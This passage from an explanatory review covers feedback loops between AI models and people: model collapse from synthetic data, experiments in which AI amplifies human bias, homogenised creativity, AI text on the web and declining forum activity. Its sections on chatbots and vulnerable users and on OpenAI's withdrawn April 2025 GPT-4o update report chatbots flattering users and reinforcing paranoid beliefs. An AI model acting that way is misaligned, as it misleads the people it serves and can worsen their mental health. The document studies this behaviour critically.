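| Method | Average synthetic share | Final perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 89% | about 189 million |
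| Fixed share | 50% | 13.7 |
| Feedback | 27% | 11.9 |
| Feedback settings in shuffled order | 29% | 11.6 |
| Fixed share | 27% | 10.9 |

Fixing the share of real text at 27%, the average under feedback, worked better than the feedback itself, and shuffled settings did about as well as the original ones. So the benefit came from the amount of real text, not from responding to entropy at the right moment. Zhang answers that a developer wouldn't know the right share in advance, and that feedback should help when conditions change. That is plausible, but conditions didn't change in these runs.

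Filtering tries to select synthetic data that will move the model back towards the truth. Xu and colleagues found that without any correction, the samples per round must grow faster than in proportion to the number of rounds. (The middle column of the straight-line table shows why proportional growth is too slow.) Han, Liang and colleagues (2025) present filtering as an alternative in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*. They claim that their filter removes the error even with a constant sample size, but their proof assumes that sampling noise shrinks to zero, which requires growing samples. With constant noise, a filter that halved the existing error each round would leave a squared error of about 1.33 times one round's noise, which is still much better than unlimited growth. The filter learns from examples labelled good or bad, so it can only be as reliable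 as those labels.

Verification also depends on information from outside the model, such as a program's check that code runs or a proof is valid. Myakala and colleagues cite work in which models trained on synthetic data again improved with scale as normal when a verification signal was available. Few of the things people ask chatbots about can be checked in a comparable way.

Developers could also screen out synthetic text before training. Myakala and colleagues score a text collection by how varied its words are, how many rare phrases it contains and how much the results from three small language models differ on it. The score ranked collections by how much synthetic text they contained, but in a small training test that text hadn't reduced accuracy, so there was no lost accuracy for screening to recover. Removing more text than was synthetic was also risky.

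### From the laboratory to a society

The laboratory loops feed every output straight back into training without anyone reading it. In a society, people reject or correct some of an AI's text, which adds information from outside the loop, so the experiments are too pessimistic in that respect. But people also learn from the AI's text, and this makes the experiments too optimistic, because their "fresh" data comes from a fixed source that the model can't affect. If people have picked up the AI's habits, a 10% share of new human writing corrects the model less than the same share of fresh data does in the laboratory.

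Model size also matters, but its effect is uncertain. Larger datasets reduce sampling error, but Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, cite evidence that larger models can amplify collapse. Most experiments also follow a single line of models, whereas real developers train their models on one another's output. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that few researchers have studied the long-term effects. Different models might preserve different rare content, or they might pass shared errors to one another.

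A round of retraining has no fixed length in time, and people may run a text through the same chatbot several times before its next version exists. Each pass changes the text without changing the model. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* examines this process and finds that it need not reduce the diversity of sentences, so results about retraining don't apply to it.

The tests also measure how far a model is from a dataset, which is a poor measure of its effect on people. A model could match the frequencies of human writing perfectly while its users stopped checking its claims, and a model that had lost some rare words might do its users no harm. Researchers have to include people in their experiments to find out how much of an AI's output people absorb and pass on.

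## Experiments with people

Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured a small human error at each step as it passed from people to an AI and then to other people. Their experiments, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, had 1,401 participants.

### From 53% to 65%

In the first experiment, 50 people saw 100 groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.08% of the time. This bias shrank with practice, and more than half of it came from the first quarter of the trials.

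Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. On 300 new groups, half of them sadder, the network answered "more sad" 65.33% of the time. It had increased the bias from about 3 percentage points to about 15.

The network amplified the bias more when the answers it learned from were noisier. People had judged only 63% of the groups correctly. When the researchers instead used correct answers and switched 3% of them to create the same bias, the network's bias stayed at 3 points. When they used random answers, 53% of them "more sad", the network answered "more sad" every time. If the faces give no clue to the label, the best strategy is to always answer "more sad", which is right 53% of the time. An AI that has to pick the most likely answer can therefore turn a slight majority into unanimity. If it chose answers at random in proportion to their probability,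 it would still answer "more sad" 53% of the time. Beam search made the text less varied in the early collapse experiments for a similar reason.

### What the next people learned

Fifty new people first judged 150 groups alone and showed no overall bias, answering "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more, and each time they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. "More sad" rose to 56.3% of their first answers overall, and to 61.4% in the last of six blocks. Because people gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer for that group, the rise reflects a shift in their own judgement and not just deference to the AI.

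For comparison, the researchers replaced the network with people, who studied the original group's answers and then judged new faces. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not reliably different from the original 53%. Another 50 people saw these answers and did not become more biased. This doesn't prove that people learn less from other people than from an AI, since the human source had much less bias to pass on. To separate the effect of the source from that of its reputation, Glickman and Sharot also mislabeled the source for some participants.

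| Actual source | What participants were told | Changed their answer after a disagreement | "More sad", first block to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| AI | Another person | 17% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | AI | 32% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | Another person | 11% | no reliable change |

People gave way two to three times as often when the label led them to think they were disagreeing with an AI. Both the label and the source affected how far people's first answers drifted over time. In the model by Qiu and colleagues, trust in the AI helps determine whether a population locks in, and in this experiment a sentence of instructions changed that trust.

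### Accurate advice and biased images

The same kind of learning can improve people's judgement. In the second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots in a moving cloud were heading right. They worked with three algorithms for 30 trials each. One was always correct, one gave answers about 25 points too high on average, and one was noisy but unbiased. With the biased algorithm, people's own estimates shifted upwards by about 2 points. With the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. In longer versions with a single algorithm, the bias reached 5.0 points and the improvement reached 3.6 points.

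Participants thought that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but Glickman and Sharot found no difference in actual influence when they used two standardised measures. This doesn't prove that the effects were equal, but it suggests that people can't be relied on to notice which advice has changed them.

The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When prompted for photos of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. Before and after seeing these images, 50 people repeatedly chose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32.4% of the time before and 38.2% after. The share fell slightly among 50 others who looked at abstract patterns instead. The first group had just seen hundreds of pictures labelled as financial managers, so some may have guessed what the researchers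 were looking for.

### A rough gain

These results allow a rough estimate of the gain, g, which here is the factor by which the AI amplifies people's bias, multiplied by the share of the AI's bias that people take up. The table gives estimates of that share, based on the published averages.

| Task | Distance between the AI and people's starting point | How far people moved | Share taken up |
|---|---|---|---|
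| Faces, whole session | 15.4 points | 6.4 points | 0.42 |
| Faces, last block | 15.4 points | 11.5 points | 0.75 |
| Dots, 30 trials | 24 points | 2.0 points | 0.08 |
| Dots, five blocks | about 25 points | 5.0 points | 0.20 |
| Financial managers | 53 points | 5.8 points | 0.11 |

For the faces, the network multiplied the bias by about 5 and people took up about 42% of the network's bias, so the gain is about 2.1. A bias would roughly double each round until the network called every group sad. If people still took up 42% of the network's bias at that point, they would answer "more sad" about 71% of the time. With the nearly correct training labels, the network didn't amplify the bias at all, so the gain would be about 0.4 and the bias would fade. Whether the bias grows may therefore depend less on how suggestible people are than on how noisy their answers are when the AI learns from them.

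The estimate of 2.1 is probably too high for most real loops, because the network learned only from people's answers and a developer usually has other data. If people who had used the AI supplied only a fifth of the training labels, and the rest stayed as they were, the gain would fall to about 0.4. People would also probably stop trusting an AI that called every group sad. However, the share of the AI's bias that people adopted was still rising when the face experiment ended, which could push the gain up.

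### Reversing a stereotype

An AI can also move people away from a bias they already have. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 782 people looked at strangers' faces and chose words to describe their characters. Earlier raters had scored how strongly they associated each word with men or women. The researchers measured bias as the gap between the average scores of the words participants chose for men and for women.

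In the first two experiments, participants judged 24 faces alone, choosing two of six words for each, and showed a stereotypical bias. They then judged 24 new faces with two of the words highlighted as an AI's recommendation, though the researchers had prepared the recommendations in advance. When the recommendations matched the stereotype, participants' bias grew. When the researchers set them against the stereotype, with typically "male" words for every woman and typically "female" words for every man, participants ended up biased in the opposite direction. Participants moved towards the target the researchers had chosen, and nothing in the interaction itself corrected the stereotype.

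In the second experiment, participants' final bias was 46% as large as the bias in the recommendations when the recommendations matched the stereotype, and 29% as large when they opposed it. Allan and colleagues conclude that advice against a stereotype is less persuasive. But these figures measure where participants ended up, not how far they moved, and participants already leaned toward the stereotype. If their starting bias was about 14% as large as the bias in the recommendations, giving both kinds of advice the same weight, 37.5%, would produce the same figures. Acceptance rates support the conclusion better, but only for men, for whom participants accepted fewer recommendations that opposed the stereotype. For women, the direction made no difference.

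In the last two experiments, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 turned sets of three words into short character descriptions. Descriptions based on neutral words removed participants' bias in the third experiment but not in the fourth, where GPT-3.5 was free to reword them. The fourth experiment's descriptions contained fewer of the exact words that participants could choose from, so some of the third experiment's effect may have come from people picking words they had just read.

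In the experiments in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, stereotypical AI images did not increase implicit gender bias (people's automatic associations), while images that went against the stereotype reduced it. This doesn't contradict the result for financial managers, because participants in that test made a deliberate choice. But fewer than 5% of participants preferred the images that went against the stereotype. A developer who trained a model on users' preferences might therefore remove the images that had reduced their bias.

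### Variety across a group

A shared AI can improve each person's work while making a group's work more alike. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), plot ideas from an AI made individual stories more creative but more similar. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combined six such experiments from four studies and found that groups using AI produced less varied ideas, by 0.86 standard deviations on average, a large effect that remained when any one experiment was left out. But the results differed so much between experiments that, by a standard calculation from the published figures, a new experiment could plausibly find anything from a reduction of 2.5 standard deviations to an increase of 0.8.

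Some of this variation probably comes from how people use the AI. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by giving the AI different personas. They argue that the loss of variety may come from deploying an AI in the same way for everyone, and that designers can avoid it. If so, people could keep a variety of styles even if they all used one dominant AI. Pay may matter too. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) raises the objection that people in experiments may accept the first suggestion because they want to finish quickly. Someone whose career depends on being original has more reason to reject it.

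Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, divided the writing of a story into six steps: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. For some stories, a different person did each step, and for others, a separate copy of GPT-4 Turbo did. Independent raters scored the AI stories higher for overall creativity, at 5.10 out of 7 against 4.35, but the AI stories were much more alike. Their diversity was 0.19, compared with 0.53 for the human stories, on a scale where zero means that all stories written from the same prompt are identical in meaning.

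Repeated revision made the human stories more alike, but not the AI stories. Between the draft and the second revision, diversity fell by 0.11 among the human stories and rose by 0.024 among the AI stories. The prompt was about an AI waking into consciousness, but one human draft drifted to a young man sleeping on a bench, and the next writer turned him into the AI. People can therefore lose variety by correcting one another, even without AI. The AI chains already had little variety to lose, partly because every copy was the same model with the same instructions. Copies of a dominant AI would also share a model, but their users would give them different instructions.

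Li and colleagues also tested chains in which a person filled one role and AI filled the rest. When people wrote the plan, the finished stories became more varied and no less creative. When people did the revising, the stories also became more varied, but less creative. People who wrote or reviewed the draft had much less effect on variety. This may be because the AI mostly reworded and elaborated what it received, so an unusual plan survived the later steps, while people more often cut or changed parts of the plot. The effect of an outside signal therefore depends on where it enters the chain as well as on its size.

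Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, found a different pattern with 879 participants. People and AIs in 25-position grids repeatedly chose, changed and passed on stories. The AI-only networks at first produced more varied stories than the human-only or mixed ones, but the mixed networks overtook them over time. The AIs kept little of the original stories, whereas those in Li's chains kept most of the plot. Both experiments suggest that adding people to a group of AIs can increase variety, but their results differ on whether AIs on their own produce similar stories at the start. Neither team retrained the AI on the stories.

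### After the AI is gone

A developer may collect new training data weeks or months after people have used the old model, so the gain depends on how much of the model's effect on them remains by then. If half the effect had worn off, the estimated gain of 2.1 for the faces would fall to about 1, the boundary between a loop that settles and one that runs away.

There is evidence that the effects outlast the interaction. Scientific American reported on an October 2023 study, led by the psychologist Helena Matute, in which people kept showing a bias they had picked up from an AI after they stopped using it. In the experiment by Yakura and colleagues, people kept using a chatbot's synonyms when they described new pictures without it. The preference for white men as financial managers also appeared after the images were gone. But a test in the same session can't distinguish a lasting change from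 one that fades overnight. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the effects they found last, but suggest that the duration depends on the length of exposure and on how obvious the bias is.

### Chatbots and vulnerable users

A chatbot can form a much faster loop within a single conversation, without any retraining. Each reply depends on what the user has already written, so a belief that the user expresses shapes the next reply, which may strengthen the belief. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) suggest that this loop could worsen mental illness. Folie à deux is a psychiatric condition in which two people share and reinforce the same delusion.

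The proposed mechanism begins with chatbots that have learned from people's ratings to agree too readily. Suppose a user suspects that colleagues are plotting against him. A chatbot that treats the suspicion as reasonable gives him what looks like independent confirmation. He returns more certain, and the chatbot adapts to his certainty. If he also begins to avoid other people, he loses the contacts who might have contradicted him, and the feedback loop grows stronger. Dohnány and colleagues think that people with psychosis are at particular risk, because they are more likely to form confident beliefs from little evidence.

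Dohnány and colleagues tested only in simulation whether a chatbot and its user can increase each other's paranoia. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. In 300 ten-turn conversations, each side's paranoia increased the other's. This shows that the model adapts to paranoid language, but a language model playing a patient can't show how a patient would respond. Some of the chatbots also had instructions to encourage paranoia. The researchers acknowledge that their simulation provides little evidence about human thinking and present it as groundwork for controlled tests.

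Experiments with people support one part of the mechanism, the link from flattery to greater reliance. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Cheng and colleagues found in 2026 that overly agreeable answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, and increased their trust in the AI and dependence on it. However, this finding concerns ordinary disputes, not delusions. There is also little evidence that seeing a chatbot as human makes people easier to influence. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which people's beliefs about general knowledge shifted more when they saw the chatbot as intelligent, while seeing it as conscious mattered less.

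### One pass and many rounds

In the face experiment, Glickman and Sharot measured both halves of a feedback loop, but they did not train a second network on the answers of people who had used the first. That modest extension would show whether the second network was more biased than the first, as a gain of 2.1 predicts, or whether something had begun to limit the growth. Until then, estimates of the gain come from multiplying links that the researchers measured separately. With amplification between one and five, and uptake between 0.08 and 0.75, the gain could be anywhere from 0.08 to 3.7. That range includes both loops that settle almost at once and loops that run away.

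The participants also couldn't ask a friend, try another AI or stop listening, as people usually can. With those options, some would leave a bad adviser, while others would seek out one that agreed with them, so it is unclear which way this limitation biases the results.

An experiment on separate individuals also cannot show how a whole population would respond. The independent mistakes of a thousand people mostly cancel out in the average, but a six-point shift that they all learned from the same AI does not. A population may also correct itself in ways that no individual does, as podcast speakers seem to have done when "delve" became known as a sign of AI writing. Testing that would require people to talk to one another for months while the AI learns from them.

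## What has been observed in deployed systems

Commercial chatbots already learn from some of what millions of people write to one another. To observe the whole loop, a researcher would have to show that an AI changed what people say or do, that those changes reached a later training set, and that the later model changed as a result. Almost every study of a deployed system covers only one of these links. It is usually the first, because the other two occur mostly inside AI companies.

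### Conversations before and after an update

Qiu and colleagues looked for traces of the full loop in WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a third-party website. They removed repetitive messages that probably came from software. The remaining records cover a year in which the site switched to newer versions of both models. They reasoned that if each new version had learned from people's earlier conversations and fed common ideas back to them, people's own messages should become less varied after a switch.

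To measure variety, they used a language model to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged these in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad clusters near the trunk. They concentrated on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. For any two concepts, let f be the share of the tree inside the smallest cluster that contains both. It is close to one for unrelated concepts and tiny for near-identical ones. Their main measure, lineage diversity, is then

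diversity = 1 − log(average of 1/f) / log(size of the tree)

The score is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are all the same. Because the formula averages 1/f, a few near-identical pairs can dominate it. If one pair in a thousand were identical and all the others unrelated, the score would fall from 1 to about 0.45. The score therefore falls sharply when many people mention exactly the same thing, which a news story could cause as well as an AI. Qiu and colleagues also tried five other measures, some of which don't have this weakness.

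Over the year, moral, political and religious concepts became less diverse in messages to GPT-4 but more diverse in messages to GPT-3.5. Across all concepts, diversity fell for both models. People may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the difference on moral and political subjects. The GPT-4 records also have a four-month gap.

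A sharper test is whether the trend changed on the day the site switched versions, since most other influences on people's messages change gradually. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three switches with data. For the last GPT-3.5 update, however, only two of the six measures showed a statistically clear downturn, and one suggested an upturn. The team then followed the most active 1% of users, comparing each person with themselves over time. All six measures suggested a loss of diversity after updates, but the result was clear on only two, which did not include the main measure.

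Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why diversity fell. If an update makes a model refuse more requests or write better code, people will ask it for different things, even if it learned nothing from their earlier messages. WildChat records how people respond to a new model but not what that model was trained on, so the team had to assume that OpenAI trained on conversations like these. The messages are also a poor guide to belief, because someone who stops asking a chatbot about abortion may hold the same view as before. The analysis therefore doesn't test the paper's trust threshold.

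### Words that spread and then retreated

Studies of vocabulary isolate AI's effect on people better because they can compare words that chatbots favour with words they don't. The rise of "delve" in podcasts was part of a wider pattern. Yakura and colleagues tracked 3,535 words and ranked them by how strongly early ChatGPT models preferred them. Of the 36 most favoured, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts after ChatGPT's release, 13 of them clearly, while 8 became less common, 2 of them clearly. At its peak, the typical word in this group was about 50% more common than expected from the comparison words.

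The effect was weaker in podcasts on topics further from science. Use of "delve" rose by about 32% in education podcasts and 31% in business podcasts over the same months, but by 9% in a sample from all categories, and it fell by 7% in sports podcasts. This is what one would expect if the word spread from the people who used ChatGPT most, though the smaller figures could easily be due to chance.

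Ordinary change in English does not easily explain the rise, because it was concentrated among the words that ChatGPT favoured most, and the words that ChatGPT avoided did not become rarer. A change in the subjects of conversation is also a poor fit, because "delve" and "meticulous" don't belong to any one subject, unlike "vaccine", which surged during the pandemic and then declined. Some speakers may have been reading lines that a chatbot had written, which is harder to rule out. The team screened out scripted speech with a classifier that was about 90% accurate, so some will have remained, although their experiment shows that people also pick up a chatbot's words when they speak freely.

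"Delve" is also one of the few cases in which outsiders can see how later models behaved. By the time OpenAI released GPT-5, published text contained more of the word than before ChatGPT, so a model that faithfully copied its data would have used it more. GPT-5's preference for it was much weaker than earlier models', and Yakura and colleagues found that some later versions removed it when editing people's text. Something in OpenAI's training had counteracted the feedback. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it was a deliberate correction, a change in what raters liked or a side effect of other work.

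Correcting one word doesn't correct the general tendency. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), counted several habits of AI writing on English web pages published after ChatGPT's release. The table gives uses per 10,000 words.

| Six months from | Words that AI favours | Em dashes | "It's not just X, it's Y" |
|---|---|---|---|
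| January 2023 | 11.9 | 5.8 | 0.9 |
| January 2024 | 25.7 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| January 2025 | 24.8 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| January 2026 | 26.0 | 11.2 | 2.4 |

The words typical of AI text stopped spreading in early 2024, when "delve" was becoming notorious, even though the amount of AI text kept growing. The use of em dashes then doubled within two years. People and developers seem to have suppressed the signs of AI writing they had learned to recognise, while other signs spread. But these counts mix pasted AI text with people's own writing, so they don't measure how much people have adopted these habits themselves. The list of typical words also includes ordinary ones such as "key" and "significant".

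### How much of the web AI has written

The feedback from published text to training data depends partly on how much of that text an AI wrote. Visokay and colleagues collected 5.1 million web pages from 71 crawls going back to 2019 and estimated that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Bestvater and colleagues got much lower figures using the same archive and one of the same detectors, Open Pangram.

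| Pages | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | Bestvater and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In English | 33% | 10% |
| .com sites | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| .org sites | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% | 0.8% |

Some of the gap comes from what each team counted. Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages the detector flagged as written or substantially edited by AI. Visokay and colleagues included lighter editing, left out very short pages, and used a statistical model to correct for false alarms and missed cases. Their figures for web addresses also cover all languages, whereas Pew's cover only English. The teams agree on the ranking and the upward trend, but their estimates of the level differ by a factor of three or more.

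Detectors are much better at recognising text that an AI wrote entirely than text that it edited. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, and both rarely labelled an essay as AI-written. Counting essays labelled "mixed" as well made false alarms much more common, and also accepting less confident labels raised them about tenfold for one detector. A broader definition of AI text therefore catches more real use but also produces more false alarms.

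Errors can also fall on particular groups. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) recounts a test in which seven earlier detectors flagged an average of 61.3% of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. Visokay and colleagues used early web pages to estimate their detectors' false alarm rates for different kinds of site. Almost no page can have contained chatbot text in 2019, yet even their corrected estimates for that year ranged from 0.8% to 4.9%, depending on how well connected the site was. The published margin for 2026, from 22.9% to 24.4%, therefore looks too narrow.

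Detectors may mistake more human writing for AI text as people learn to write like chatbots. Visokay and colleagues allow for a change in the rate of false alarms since 2022, but no later sample of web pages is as certain to be human-written as the earlier ones.

It is also unclear whether the AI share of new writing is still rising. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. But according to the Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and these are not a random selection. Visokay and colleagues cite work by the firm Graphite, which found that the AI share of newly published English articles was roughly constant from early 2025 to early 2026. If that were true of the whole web and people added pages at a steady pace, growth in the total AI share would slow. Visokay and colleagues instead found that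 it sped up from 4.6 to 8.1 percentage points a year. Articles may be unrepresentative, since businesses also use AI to write product pages and fill small websites.

For training, the kind of page matters as much as the total amount of AI text. In August 2026, AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites, such as those of small local businesses, and on 11.6% of pages from the most connected, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. The two least connected groups account for about 79% of the growth in AI text since the end of 2021. A developer who gives more weight to well-connected sites will therefore collect less AI text than average. Neither study had data on which pages any company selected from the crawl.

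### Fewer questions in public

The amount of human writing can also fall in absolute terms, and the best-known case is the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. *An exploratory analysis of Community-based Question-Answering Platforms and GPT-3-driven Generative AI* (2024) reports that users posted between 240,000 and 280,000 new questions a month until January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. From April 2023, the monthly count stayed below 180,000 for the rest of the study period. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) found 22% fewer answers after the release than in a comparison period before it. Neither comparison shows that ChatGPT caused the decline, since the site might have been losing users anyway.

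In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023) compared Stack Overflow with its Russian and Chinese counterparts and with two mathematics forums, where they expected ChatGPT to be a weaker substitute. Activity on Stack Overflow fell by 15.6% relative to these sites, and their later published version put the fall at about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. Users' votes on posts hardly changed, which suggests that post quality stayed about the same.

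Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, question how far such results can be trusted. They compared 26 Reddit communities that give factual advice on subjects such as law and personal finance with 90 hobby communities that a chatbot can't easily replace. In the first six months, posting in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the margin of error excludes a fall of more than 3.4%.

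Repeating the calculation for 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could have had no effect, produced changes as large as those other researchers had attributed to it. For example, communities devoted to idle curiosity shrank by 18.3% relative to the hobby groups after the release, but they had already been shrinking by about 18% a year, so the drop doesn't by itself show that people were taking their questions to a chatbot.

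Ibrahim and Zaki also checked whether AI-written posts had replaced human ones and kept the total steady. They compared how average detector scores had changed in the two groups, so that any constant bias in the detector would cancel out. By 2024 and 2025, the AI share of posts had risen two or three percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones. Hiding even the smallest decline reported for Reddit would have required a difference of 5.1 points.

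Ibrahim and Zaki's result is a good reason to distrust simple before-and-after comparisons, but it doesn't overturn the finding for Stack Overflow. They write that no earlier study used a comparison group that covered the same months and that AI could not easily replace. Yet del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow over the same weeks with sites where they expected ChatGPT to have less effect. Ibrahim and Zaki are right that, with this method, anything else that affected only Stack Overflow, such as a change in its moderation, is also attributed to ChatGPT. But chatbots were useful for programming early on, so programmers had more reason than most to stop asking in public. ChatGPT probably caused much of the decline, although the size of its effect is uncertain. Another team's estimate for the same site rose from 2.6% in a conference paper to 14% in the later version.

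The effect of this decline on shared knowledge depends on which questions disappeared. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites evidence that posts fell most for the most widely used programming languages, and that the remaining questions were longer and harder. The thousandth question about a common error adds little, but the first question about a new piece of software matters more because no earlier answer exists for people or models to learn from. Total post counts don't distinguish between these two kinds of question.

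Kallel and El Louadi raise the possibility that programmers have moved their reasoning to private chats. If so, a company that trains on its users' conversations may still learn how they solved a problem, while other programmers and rival developers can't. In the one-line loop, the outside signal would then remain strong for the dominant AI and weaken for everyone else, which could increase its dominance.

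### How far a platform can steer people

The strongest evidence about steering comes from search engines, because researchers can change what a person sees without the company's help. Researchers call the quantity they want to measure performative power. It is the largest average change in people's behaviour that a platform could cause by acting differently. If z(q) is the outcome for a search q under the current ranking and z′(q) is the outcome under another one, then

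performative power = the largest average of |z(q) − z′(q)| over all the rankings the platform could choose

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) estimated a lower limit on how much a search engine can influence what its users click. They used a browser extension that randomly rearranged Google and Bing results for more than 80 people as they searched as usual. Over five months and about 57,000 searches, moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. Adding advertisements or shopping boxes as well cut them by 66%. The result itself stayed the same, so only its position and surroundings can explain the difference. The estimate is a lower limit because the company could make other changes with larger effects.

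A platform's power also depends on its reach. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give an example in which 80% of a shopping site's visitors from search engines come through Google, and 70% of those arrive when the site is among the top two results. If a demotion removes about 53% of the clicks from those positions, Google can influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's search traffic. A search engine with the same effect on each user but a tenth of the reach would have a tenth of the power. This measures dominance more precisely than market share does, and it can be used to estimate how much traffic a search engine can redirect through its rankings, a question that arose in a real case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

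The size of the effect depends on what the platform moves. *Performative Power* (2022) applies the idea to an earlier study of search advertisements. In that study, the top slot received about 0.5 more clicks per hundred views than the second, a 21% increase over the second slot's average.

These experiments measured how ranking changes clicks, the first step in Hardt's retraining loop, but not how clicks then change ranking. A ranking system trained on raw clicks would partly learn to repeat its own past rankings, as in the policing model. The strength of that effect depends on the corrections a company applies, which it does not publish. A short experiment also can't show whether people would lose trust in a search engine that kept putting poor results first.

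### Recommendations and opinions

Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested the recommender's part in the feedback loop between YouTube and its users in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024). They built automated accounts that copied real users' viewing histories. Some accounts then kept watching what the user had actually watched, while others followed only YouTube's recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed the recommendations watched less partisan material, and the difference was largest for those with the most partisan histories.

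They also tested how long YouTube's recommendations reflected an old preference. When an account with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video stopped reflecting that history after about 30 videos, while those on the home page changed more slowly. By contrast, the news site in the model by Rossi and colleagues never discarded old clicks, so it became harder to redirect over time. Because the YouTube accounts were run by bots, which have no opinions to change, this method can't show whether people who had watched the same recommendations would still have wanted to switch.

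For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users from the usual feed to a chronological one for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent less time on the platforms and saw noticeably different content, but the researchers found no significant change in their political polarisation. In a 2024 experiment on X, formerly Twitter, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to make posts hostile to political opponents more or less prominent. Within ten days, seeing fewer of these posts made people feel slightly warmer towards the other party, by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel slightly colder.

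These results fit together if the type of content matters more than whether an algorithm chose its order. They count against the idea that an ordinary feed rapidly radicalises most of its users. They are weaker evidence about slow change, because an effect too small to detect in three months could add up over ten years. The Facebook experiment also couldn't measure what would happen if the feed changed for everyone, because it changed the feeds of individuals while their friends, journalists and politicians continued to use and respond to the normal one. Qiu and colleagues cite reviews of research on echo chambers that had not reached a firm conclusion, and they list the YouTube study among the evidence on both sides.

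### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model flatter users, is a rare public example of a feedback signal changing a model and the operator reversing the change. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version.

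In control terms, most of OpenAI's sensors failed. By the company's account, its standard tests looked good, a small trial with users was positive, and it had no test specifically for flattery. Some expert testers said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead. The sensor that worked was the many users who remembered the previous version from a few days earlier, noticed the difference and complained. The corrector was a group of staff with the authority to act and an older model to return to.

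OpenAI corrected the problem quickly because the change was sudden, easy to see in a screenshot and embarrassing to the company, which won't always be the case. If flattery had increased by the same amount over twenty small updates, users would have had no recent version to compare with, and their thumbs-up clicks would have kept rewarding it. The episode shows that ratings can push a model in a bad direction, but not how far the loop would have gone without intervention, because OpenAI withdrew the model before its answers could collect many new ratings for further training.

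A reversal in August 2025 shows the limits of complaints as a sensor. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, but many users missed the older model, which they found warmer, and their complaints led the company to restore it for paying subscribers within days. In April, complaints had moved the company away from a model that pleased people too much. Users complain when a model departs from what they are used to, whether or not the familiar model was good for them. A society that relied on complaints alone would therefore tend to keep whatever it had already adopted.

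### Drift, stability and lock-in

The clearest evidence of drift is in language and in the make-up of the web. The AI share of web pages has risen in every kind of site that Visokay and colleagues examined, and nothing has reversed the rise so far. A growing share of the text that future models could learn from has therefore been written or edited by earlier ones. This isn't in itself evidence of harm, since people chose to publish the text.

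There is also evidence of correction, but only for particular features, such as the word "delve" and GPT-4o's flattery. In both cases people could describe the problem in a few words and remember how things had been shortly before. Nobody has documented a similar correction for a gradual change in the questions people ask or the arguments they find natural. Such corrections may happen without anyone recording them, so their absence from the literature is only weak evidence that they don't happen.

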